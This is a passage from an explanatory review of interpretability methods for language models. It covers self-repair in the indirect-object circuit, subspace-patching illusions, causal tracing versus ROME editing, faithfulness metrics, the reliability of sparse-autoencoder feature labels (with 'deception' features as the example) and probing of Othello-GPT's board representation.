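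Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this information to steer the last group, the Name Mover heads, away from "John", and the Name Movers copy the remaining name to the output. They removed heads by mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. This preserved the grammar and removed the information about which name was repeated. Zero ablation had given them noisy results.

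The researchers had good evidence that the three Name Movers matter. Changing only what these heads send directly to the output sharply reduced the logit difference. The heads' weights also suggested that they copy names. In a calculation of what each head would output if it attended fully to a name, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. But removing all three heads at once reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent.

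Other heads had taken over from the removed Name Movers. Wang and colleagues selected the eight with the largest direct effect after the removal and called them Backup Name Movers. Before the removal, four of them had behaved much like Name Movers, while the others had done various things, such as copying both names equally.

Wang and colleagues suspected that compensation came from dropout, which trains a network to work with some units missing. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that ablating one attention layer made another compensate even in models trained without dropout. Dropout therefore isn't required for compensation, though it might strengthen it.

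*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures how common compensation is on ordinary text. For each head in the model Pythia-1B, it replaces the head's output on the 2 per cent of tokens where the head has the largest direct effect. It then compares the direct effect lost with the change in the final score. In the invented example, head A loses a direct effect of 3.0 and the score falls by 1.0, so the self-repair is 2.0. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it rarely cancelled the effect of the ablation completely. A single ablation can therefore still detect these heads, but it will underestimate their direct effects.

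Self-repair can occur even if the network has no backup component. Wang and colleagues had found two heads that lower the score of whatever name they attend to. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that these heads explain 39 per cent of the self-repair in the indirect-object task. When the Name Movers are ablated, the two heads attend less to the correct name and so suppress it less. The Backup Name Movers instead attend more to the name and copy it.

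Compensation also makes it harder to tell whether a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a smaller one that left out the backup heads and the suppressing heads. By itself, the smaller circuit came within 0.1 of the whole model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit, which fell short by 0.46. But the smaller circuit would perform badly without the Name Movers, whereas the whole model can still do the task without them.

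They therefore tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and checking whether both were affected equally. The full circuit passed when they removed heads at random or by type. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, they found some for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original logit difference. The circuit therefore explains what usually happens well, but not everything the model can do when heads are missing.

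### Did the patch use a normally inactive pathway?

Researchers often patch a single direction instead of a whole component, because they expect a model to represent a concept as a direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can produce the expected answer through a mechanism the model never uses on its own.

They illustrated this with a network that has one input, three hidden units and one output, and simply returns its input. The first unit copies the input but has no connection to the output. The second is always 0, but the output would count it twice if it were anything else. The third copies the input and passes it on. An input of 1 gives hidden values of (1, 0, 1) and an output of

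2 × 0 + 1 = 1

An input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5.

Now suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in the activation from 5 along the direction that combines the first two units equally. This patch sets their sum to 5, as it was in the other run, and leaves the difference between them at 1. The first unit therefore becomes 3 and the second becomes 2. The output is

2 × 2 + 1 = 5

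The first two units don't carry the input to the output, though the researcher might conclude that they do. One is disconnected, and the other is always 0 in normal use. Replacing both units completely gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1.

The same thing can happen in a language model. Besides attention heads, each layer usually has a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each token's numbers separately. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP expands them to 3,072 values and then compresses the result to 768, so at least 2,304 directions in the expanded values cannot affect its output. A patch can combine one of these with a direction that normally stays constant but could affect the output.

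Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that represents which of the two names comes first in the indirect-object sentences. This method learns whichever direction changes the model's answer most effectively when patched. They searched in the MLP of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and in the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer adds to for each token.

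| Activation patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that cannot affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the Name Movers cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

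A reduction of 100 per cent means the model no longer prefers either name on average, and anything higher means it prefers the wrong one. Patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right answer, so the effect of the learned direction doesn't reflect what the MLP normally contributes. The effect also shrank greatly when the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they still found a direction with an even stronger effect, which is another reason to doubt that the original direction reflected something the MLP had learned.

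In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". Their first objection is that even the third unit of the small network would fail the check for disconnected parts, although Makelov and colleagues regard that unit as the right answer. If we remove the part of the unit's direction that cannot affect the output, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

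That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues' patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and if the vector is rescaled, the patch gives 5 and the third unit passes the check. But the misleading direction then also passes, because only one combination of hidden units affects the output and both directions reduce to it. So the check can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in the small network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where many combinations affect the output, and the comparison with the whole MLP doesn't rely on this check.

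Wu and colleagues also argue that the small network can be described in more than one way. A network that computes *x* − *x* + *x* can be said to copy its input through either of the positive terms. Makelov and colleagues accept that choosing different axes would make the misleading direction the faithful one. In GPT-2, however, the new axes would have to mix an MLP with the residual stream, which are different parts of the model. The MLP might still contain two real signals that normally cancel out, in which case patching one would reveal something the model computes. Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible because, by their argument, every MLP between two components that exchange information would contain such a pair.

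The direction has a substantial effect for one component, even though it changes only 4.2 per cent of answers. It reduces GPT-2's average logit difference of about 3.5 by 46.7 per cent, which lowers the odds in favour of the correct name from about 33:1 to about 6.5:1. Wu and colleagues point out that a large percentage reduction can be trivial if the difference was small to begin with, but here it was not. The low rate of changed answers therefore doesn't show that there is no illusion to explain.

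Their criticism of another experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction in that experiment on a single pair of facts, and a search that flexible could probably make the model give almost any answer. The indirect-object experiment does not have this problem, because Makelov and colleagues tested its directions on new names and sentence templates.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) returns to the dispute and compares patching learned directions with patching the whole activation at the same place. It notes that even the direction Makelov and colleagues validated had a larger effect when patched than the whole residual stream did, so part of a learned direction's effect may come from searching for a strong effect, even when the direction is a good one. The paper also shows that checking the size of an edit isn't enough. A patch along a direction never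 moves the activation further than replacing it completely would, but it can still activate an inactive pathway.

### Does editing a fact show where the model stores it?

Researchers sometimes support a claim that a component stores a fact by showing that the fact changes when they change the component. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the places where a model appears to store a fact are the best places to edit that fact.

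Causal tracing is used to locate facts in a model. For the sentence "The Space Needle is in the city of", the researcher adds random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.92 to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations a few layers at a time and measures how much the probability recovers. If restoring the MLPs in layers 4 to 8 recovers most of it, those layers appear to carry the fact.

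Hase and colleagues used ROME to edit 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, at a range of layers. ROME makes a small change to the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a new answer. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

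This might partly be a ceiling effect. ROME succeeded almost completely at every layer they tried except the last, which left little variation for causal tracing to predict. But they found much the same with other measures of success, other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these experiments the layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, which left more to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the edit had to make the model recall a fact from a noisy input, as in causal tracing.

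Hase and colleagues conclude that causal tracing measures which activations carry a fact while the model processes a sentence, whereas editing measures where a change to the weights can override that fact. Makelov and colleagues offer a mechanism for the difference, showing that a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to an intervention on one direction in an MLP, and that such an intervention can work through a normally inactive pathway. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention almost completely stopped working. If they are right, researchers should be able to edit a fact in many MLPs that don't help recall it.

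A successful edit is therefore good evidence that a researcher can control the answer from that place, but poor evidence that the model stores the fact there. It would be better evidence of storage if edits elsewhere failed, but Hase and colleagues found that they rarely did.

### How much depends on the measurement?

Researchers usually call how well a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour its faithfulness. Wang and colleagues' circuit retained 87 per cent of the model's logit difference when they ablated everything outside it. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small changes in the method and got very different scores. Ablating connections between components instead of whole components raised the score substantially, and the median was well over 100 per cent in the version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis. Replacing mean ablation with resample ablation lowered the score,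 as did ablating at every token instead of only at the positions the circuit leaves out.

The faithfulness score even depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 0.5. Averaging first and then dividing gives a faithfulness of 85 per cent, but dividing for each prompt first and then averaging gives 288 per cent, because the model's logit difference on the second prompt is so small. Miller and colleagues also found that scores varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit therefore matches the model much better on average than on individual prompts.

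Researchers also use the same names for different measures. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines the faithfulness of a circuit *C* in a model *M* as

(*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

where *m* is average performance and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. If the whole model scores 4.0, the circuit 3.4 and the fully ablated model 1.0, this gives 80 per cent, whereas dividing 3.4 by 4.0 gives 85. The paper calls a circuit complete if removing it does as much damage as ablating the whole model. This is a much simpler test than Wang and colleagues' version of completeness, which compares the circuit and the model after many different removals.

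A high faithfulness score also does not guarantee that researchers have chosen the best available circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran automatic discovery methods 30 times on each of several tasks and compared circuits of equal size found by the same method. Sometimes the circuit with the higher faithfulness score performed worse on held-out inputs, so a researcher who relied on faithfulness would have rejected the better circuit.

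Researchers can avoid these problems by using the proposed circuit to predict how the unedited model will behave on new inputs. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause more errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the part the model has to complete. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. As a matched control, they inserted the same kind of sentence about John, and the error rate was only 0.4 per cent, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors.

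The experiment involved no ablation or patch, so general damage, compensation and inactive pathways cannot explain the result. The result is good evidence that the model relies on repetition to choose between the names, but much weaker evidence for the particular 26 heads, since any circuit that detects repeated names would probably make the same mistake.

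## What else could a labelled feature reflect?

A researcher training a probe has to choose a property to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions from the activations alone, and the researcher works out afterwards what each one might represent. This can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. But the label comes from a person or a language model that has read a few passages, and it can be wrong. A feature labelled "deception" might be active on deceptive text only in the collection somebody inspected, or it might respond to a few words that often occur in such text. It might also miss many kinds of deception, or appear in only one training run.

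### From activations to labels

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation *h* into a list of numbers *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on, one for each feature. None of them is negative and most are zero. The decoder multiplies each number by the direction of its feature, *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, and adds the results to a constant *b*:

*ĥ* = *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …

Training adjusts both parts to minimise

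‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *α*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that keeps most features inactive. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the largest few values. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on Google's Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers. Between 80 and 320 features were active at a time.

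This formula has no term for concepts. Researchers expect the learned directions to match concepts because they suspect that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, with only a few present at once. If so, the concepts' own directions should rebuild the activations using only a few directions at a time. But an autoencoder can rebuild the activations fairly well without finding those directions. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations by adding together about 20 directions at a time from a known set of 3,200, some of which occurred much more often than others. All four autoencoder designs they tested accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, almost all among the most frequent, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

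With real activations nobody knows the true directions, so researchers judge features by their labels. Korznikov and colleagues showed a language model up to 15 passages on which a feature was most active and asked it to write a short description as the label. They then gave a second copy of the model the label, 50 other passages that activated the feature and 50 random ones that did not, and asked it to tell the two groups apart. The label's score is the proportion of passages the second copy sorts correctly, so guessing would score 0.5.

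A high score means only that the description predicts roughly where the feature is active, which is less than the label claims.

### The same neuron on four collections of text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, labelled single neurons by the sentences that activated them most. Neuron 221 in BERT's last layer seemed easy to interpret, but its top sentences followed a different pattern in each dataset. Among questions from Quora, they were about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described historical events. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of a coat or a briefcase.

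The researchers then asked two people to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them which sets were random. Both people found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets that most activated a neuron. For sets that most activated a random direction in BERT's activations, the figure was similar, at 82 per cent, but for random sets it was only 14 per cent. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

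Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how the activations are arranged. Similar sentences have similar activations, and each collection occupies its own region. Within a collection, the sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours and so resemble one another. The pattern is real, but it comes from one part of the collection and may not hold elsewhere.

The obvious precaution is to use more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the neurons it studies are less open to this objection because the passages that most activated them came from at least two sources. It accepts that a neuron could still be misinterpreted if it were most active in only one kind of text.

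### Features without learning

A label can also fit every collection without reflecting anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied how often this happens by training autoencoders on several versions of the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

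| Version | Token embeddings | Later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Embeddings kept | Trained | Random |
| Fully randomised | Random | Random |
| Before training | Initial random values | Initial random values |
| Noise control | New random numbers each time a token occurs | Trained |

A language model labelled 100 features sampled from each autoencoder. It was then given passages with certain tokens marked and had to judge from the label whether the marks were in the right places. In the largest model, the scores for the randomised networks overlapped with those for the trained one. Only the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomised networks scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

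The noise control helps explain the result. Its later layers are fully trained, but a word like "papers" has no consistent embedding, so no feature can respond to it reliably. In a randomised network, the word does have a consistent embedding, so a feature can respond to it, just as a probe can detect it. One feature from an untrained network was active on "papers" in passages about abrasives, essays and vehicle documents. A label that mentions the word will score well for this feature, even though the network has learned nothing.

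Labels can also make such features sound more sophisticated than they are. A feature from a fully randomised network was most active on "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model labelled it as a feature for nouns that refer to people or entities with authority over something.

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates trained networks from randomised ones, the entropy of each feature's activity over tokens. It is zero if the feature is active on a single token and higher if its activity is spread over many. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks but tended to stay lower in randomised ones. Only the trained networks had features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate labels. A high score for such a feature is therefore much better evidence of learning than a high score for one that follows a single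 word.

They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks, and other comparisons have been more favourable. They mention an earlier study of chess in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares two autoencoders that EleutherAI trained in the same way, one on a small language model and one on a randomised copy. It measures how unevenly the learned directions share the space. The result was higher for the trained network in all ten layers and stayed close to the theoretical minimum for the copy. This is good evidence that the two sets of directions differ, but it comes from a single pair of autoencoders and does not show whether any particular label is right.

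Whether a randomised network produces plausible features depends on the method. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for concepts in the individual dimensions of a network's activations, without an autoencoder. None of 175 candidates reached its threshold on randomised copies of two models, but 11 did on a randomised copy of a third. The paper attributes those 11 to similarities between the token embeddings.

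### Random directions in a trained network

As a different control, Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised part of the autoencoder. In one version they fixed every direction at random and trained only the rest. In another they fixed the encoder's weights, which largely determine when each feature is active. In a third, the directions could turn during training by at most about 37 degrees from where they started.

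The third version had an average label score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder of the same design. The researchers also tested how well the best single feature detected a concept such as the topic of a news story. The ordinary autoencoder scored 0.72, the one with fixed random directions 0.69, and the one with a random encoder 0.64.

The conclusion that the random versions match ordinary autoencoders is too strong. The ordinary autoencoder was significantly better at detecting concepts in 21 of 30 comparisons across all the models and layers tested, with only three training runs of each kind. Letting a random direction turn by up to 37 degrees also leaves a lot of room for learning. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given concept, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Turning 37 degrees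 can raise that to about 0.6.

The results for fixed random directions are harder to dismiss. They arise partly because there are so many features. If each feature had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching a concept by accident, the chance that at least one of 73,728 independent features would match it would be over 99.9 per cent. The results also arise because a trained network's activations are already well organised, which is also why Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns along random directions in BERT.

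The two kinds of control test different rival explanations. If a randomised network gives an equally good label, the label is no evidence that the trained network learned the concept. If random directions in the trained network give an equally good label, the network may well have learned the concept, but the label is poor evidence that the autoencoder has found the direction the network uses.

### The feature that missed "short"

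The passages that most activate a feature cannot show which cases it misses. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for missed cases using an easily checked property, the first letter of a word. One feature in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B seemed to represent "starts with S". It was active on most words that begin with S but inactive on "short", although the model can name the first letter of "short" and a linear probe could read that letter from the model's activation.

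A feature for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction contained only a small "starts with S" component, but the feature was so strongly active that it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature usually did. Ablating it lowered the model's score for the correct letter far more than ablating any other feature. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction and repeated the ablation, it had no significant effect. Together, the probe and the two ablations show that the model still represented the first letter of "short", but the autoencoder captured it in a different feature. Chanin and colleagues call this "feature absorption".

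The sparsity penalty encourages a specific feature to replace a more general one. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and that the model's activation on the word "short" is their sum. An autoencoder with a separate feature for each direction must set both features to 1, which gives a penalty sum of 2. If the "short" feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the activation with a value of √2, or about 1.41, while the "starts with S" feature stays off. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the second because its penalty is smaller. The same reasoning applies whenever one concept always comes with a more general one. For example, a "deception" feature could be inactive on insurance fraud if fraud has its own feature.

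Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in larger and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only if the main feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly takes over. The measure also relies on ablation, which stops working in Gemma's later layers once attention has moved the spelling information to another token.

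None of the published Gemma autoencoders identified first letters as well as a linear probe did. Korznikov and colleagues also cite *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) as evidence that features generalise poorly across tasks. The comparison with a probe is somewhat unfair to autoencoders, since only the probe learns from labelled examples. It is the right comparison for anyone who has labelled examples and wants a detector, but doing worse than a probe does not show that a feature is spurious.

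### Changing the seed

A number called the seed sets the random weights from which an autoencoder starts training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed and paired the features of the resulting autoencoders. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. In autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared. For the much smaller Pythia-160M, the figure was 42 per cent. Even with nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of the features in each were absent from the other eight.

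Some of the unshared features had very good labels. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. The feature paired with it in the other autoencoder responded to something unrelated. So a good label doesn't guarantee that a second run would find the same feature.

The amount of disagreement depends on the method. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with smaller autoencoders, longer training and an older design that uses the sparsity penalty. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and compared only the decoder directions. On average a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but most features reappeared in nearly all of them and a smaller group in almost none.

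The unstable features could be noise, or they could be arbitrary ways of dividing up something real. If the network represents the days of the week on a plane, for example, one run might describe the plane with one set of directions and another run with a different set. Gerasimov and colleagues favour the second explanation because the unstable features of different runs covered much the same region of activation space. But that region has about 60 per cent as many effective dimensions as the whole space, and a random region of that size would already contain about 60 per cent of the squared length of a random direction. Only an overlap well above 60 per cent would therefore count against noise.

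Removing unstable features also did much less harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their being less active. Labels for unstable features were more likely to mention parts of words. "Substring" appeared in 39 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent of labels for stable features.

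Stability is evidence that a feature does not depend on the starting weights, but not that its label is correct. All 96 autoencoders learned from the same activations in the same way, so a mislabelled feature that responds to the word "papers" could reappear in every one.

### Steering and its controls

Steering provides a different kind of evidence. A researcher adds the feature's direction at a chosen strength and observes how the model's output changes, rather than looking at where the feature is active. If the model then writes what the label predicts, the errors that could have produced a misleading label usually can't explain the result. In the best-known example, adding the direction of a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" reliably makes a model write about the bridge, which few rival explanations predict.

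The evidence is weaker for a label like "deception". Suppose steering with the feature raises the proportion of false answers from 5 to 30 per cent. The model may be deceiving people, or steering may have damaged its ability to recall facts. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, an online assessment of research on these features, warns that researchers often steer at five to ten times a feature's typical activity, and that output becomes repetitive or incoherent at higher strengths. It cites no measurements for these figures, but the concern is reasonable.

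The first control is to add a random direction of the same length. If false answers rise to 28 per cent, the size of the edit explains nearly all the effect. If they stay at 5 per cent, size alone does not explain the effect. But the later layers may be insensitive to most random directions, so a stricter control is to add the directions of other features, such as "formal language" or "cooking", at the same strength. These are more likely to affect the output, but they should not increase deception.

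The researcher should also measure what else steering changes. A model that has become deceptive should give false answers when they serve some purpose but still get ordinary arithmetic right, whereas a damaged model should get arithmetic wrong too. Mechanistic Validity notes that researchers seldom measure such side effects. Comparison with a random direction also cannot rule out the possibility that steering, like a patch along a learned direction, works through a pathway that is inactive in normal use.

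Korznikov and colleagues ran a related test of whether editing feature values could change one fact and leave others alone. For example, they replaced some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", aiming to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. They used a learned mask to select which features to replace. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changed and how often the others stayed the same.

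At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the ordinary autoencoder scored 0.72. The version whose directions could turn by 37 degrees scored 0.73, the one with a random encoder 0.64, and the one with fixed random directions 0.55. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would always fail on the first proportion and always succeed on the second. Relative to that baseline, fixed random directions achieved only about a quarter of the ordinary autoencoder's gain, though the researchers treat all of these versions as competitive. At layer 19 the ordinary autoencoder itself scored only 0.51, so the test could hardly have distinguished it from the other versions.

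Plain prompting is another useful comparison. If asking a model to write about bridges works, steering has to do better in some respect to be worth using. *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark of steering methods that Korznikov and colleagues cite, reports in its title that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". That result matters more for controlling a model than for judging whether a label is right, because a feature could represent bridges accurately and still be a clumsy way to bring them up. Prompting can also help test a deception label by showing what deception looks like in an undamaged model. If the label is right, steered answers should resemble the prompted ones more than they resemble the answers of a model disrupted by a random direction.

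### What a label should predict

Passages similar to the ones that suggested a label can provide only weak support for it. A researcher needs positive cases chosen without looking at the feature, preferably from several sources. These can show whether the label fits new text and how many cases the feature misses.

The negative cases matter just as much. Suppose a feature labelled "deception" is active on 90 per cent of deceptive passages, 1 per cent of random passages and 70 per cent of passages from novels. It would classify 94.5 per cent of passages correctly in a test with equal numbers of deceptive and random passages, but only 60 per cent if passages from novels replaced the random ones. Mechanistic Validity recommends using near misses such as sarcasm, fiction and hypothetical cases, and reports that researchers rarely do.

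The best near misses are those for which the rival labels would lead us to expect different activations. The table shows which inputs should activate a feature if it represents deception, false statements or talk about dishonesty.

| Passage | Deception | False statements | Talk about dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seller says that a car with a known fault runs perfectly | Active | Active | Inactive |
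| A seller misleads a buyer using only true statements | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| A student gives the wrong date by mistake | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| Someone caught in a storm says "lovely weather" | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| A newspaper reports accurately on a fraud trial | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

Before steering, the researcher should write down how the answers to each kind of question should change if the label is right, and what would count as general damage. Otherwise almost any change in the output can seem to fit a label as broad as "deception".

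The researcher can then repeat the whole procedure on randomised copies of the network. Directions in different networks aren't comparable, so the researcher checks whether any feature in the randomised copies responds to the same passages. If one does, the passages may share a word that distinguishes them from other text.

### Imperfect features as a source of hypotheses

Very few features could pass all of these tests, but for some purposes they don't have to. Paulo and Belrose regard the features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a list of what the model uses. On this view, features give researchers hypotheses to test. The "starts with S" feature was a poor detector, but it would have led a researcher to the correct hypothesis that Gemma represents first letters, which a probe and an ablation could then confirm.

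This is a good defence of autoencoders as a tool for exploration, as long as the later tests don't depend on the same feature. It also suggests that a fairer way to judge autoencoders is to compare how many hypotheses from their features and from random directions pass independent tests. If random directions led to as many correct hypotheses, training the autoencoder would have added nothing.

The defence does not extend to uses that depend on catching every case. An autoencoder that misses insurance fraud may still help someone study deception, but it would be bad at monitoring a model for deception. A second training run can also turn up thousands of features that the first one missed, so failing to find a feature for lying in one autoencoder is weak evidence that the model has no such representation. This is a problem for the hope, mentioned by Paulo and Belrose, that a complete list of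 features might let researchers verify that a model will never lie.

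## Which claims about model internals have met several different tests?

Researchers have used several different methods to test each of three well-known claims about language model internals. One is that a small model trained on board game moves keeps track of the board. Another is that certain attention heads account for most of what models learn from earlier text in a prompt. The most recent is that a model can sometimes notice when a researcher has altered its activations.

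### Does Othello-GPT represent the board?

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. To know which moves are legal, a player has to know who owns the discs along every line.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. It has eight layers, and each of its 60 tokens stands for a square where a player can put a disc. They did not give it the rules or a description of the board. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games. On new games, the top predicted move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time for the random-move version, 5.17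 per cent for the championship version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

The model might have memorised the games. To test this, Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was only 0.02 per cent on games it could not have seen. This rules out that the model recalled whole games, but it could have learned rules of thumb about which moves tend to follow which, without tracking the board.

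They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The table shows the probes' error rates after the seventh layer.

| Probe | Randomised network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 |
| Non-linear | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |

The non-linear probe was only slightly better than the linear one on the randomised network, so it could not compute the board by itself from whatever a random network preserves about the moves. It made very few errors on the network trained on random games. This is good evidence that training put information about the board into the activations, but the model might never have used it.

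To find out, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, and then let the model continue. Changing one disc makes some moves legal and others illegal, so the rules of Othello determine how the model's answers should change. If the altered board had eight legal moves, for example, the researchers compared them with the model's top eight predictions, counting the illegal moves among the predictions and the legal moves missing from them. The unedited predictions averaged 2.68 such errors, and the edit reduced the average to 0.12.

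General damage to the model cannot explain the result, because a damaged model would be very unlikely to predict the legal moves of a different board. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, so no game in the training data could have led to it. The errors still fell, from 2.59 to 0.06.

The edit might have worked through a pathway that is inactive in normal use. That seems less likely here than for the learned directions that Makelov and colleagues criticised, because the probe learned to read the board from unedited activations, not to change the model's answers. But Li and colleagues made each edit by a step-by-step search across several layers, and that search could have found such a pathway.

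### "Mine" and "yours"

Because linear probes did so badly, Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board in an essentially non-linear way. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that this conclusion came from the choice of labels. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and accuracy rose from about 75 per cent to over 99.

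Suppose that *m* is 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and that *t* is 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. If 1 stands for black and −1 for white, then

colour = *m* × *t*

A linear probe can read *m* or *t* but can't multiply them, so a linear probe for colour will fail even if the model represents the ownership of every disc perfectly.

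Nanda and colleagues also trained a probe on a randomised network, and that probe got about 35 per cent of squares right. This control is too easy to beat, since always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game would get 61.8 per cent right. The probes on the trained model did far better than this guessing rule too.

They could now turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own by adding the "mine" direction for that square at every layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly fewer than with the earlier search. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. Because these edits involved no search, it is much harder to argue that the search had produced the effect. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracy for linear probes and finds that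 they succeed even on a one-layer version of Othello-GPT.

The linear probes use 192 directions, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found that these directions have a common structure. They built a probe that learns one set of numbers for each square and another for each state, and combines the two. It reached 99 per cent accuracy with just over half as many parameters, and they could recover the original directions from it. Edits based on it also brought the errors close to zero. However, Lee and colleagues tried a range of strengths for each test position, which gave each edit several chances to succeed.

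Comparing probe directions can't replace testing them with an intervention. *MetaOthello* (2026) studies models trained on more than one variant of Othello and compares the probe directions for each variant. For one pair of variants, the directions were only moderately similar, yet those from the standard game worked about as well as the other variant's own directions for editing the model's representation of the board in that variant. Comparing the directions alone might have led a researcher to conclude that the model represented the two boards separately.

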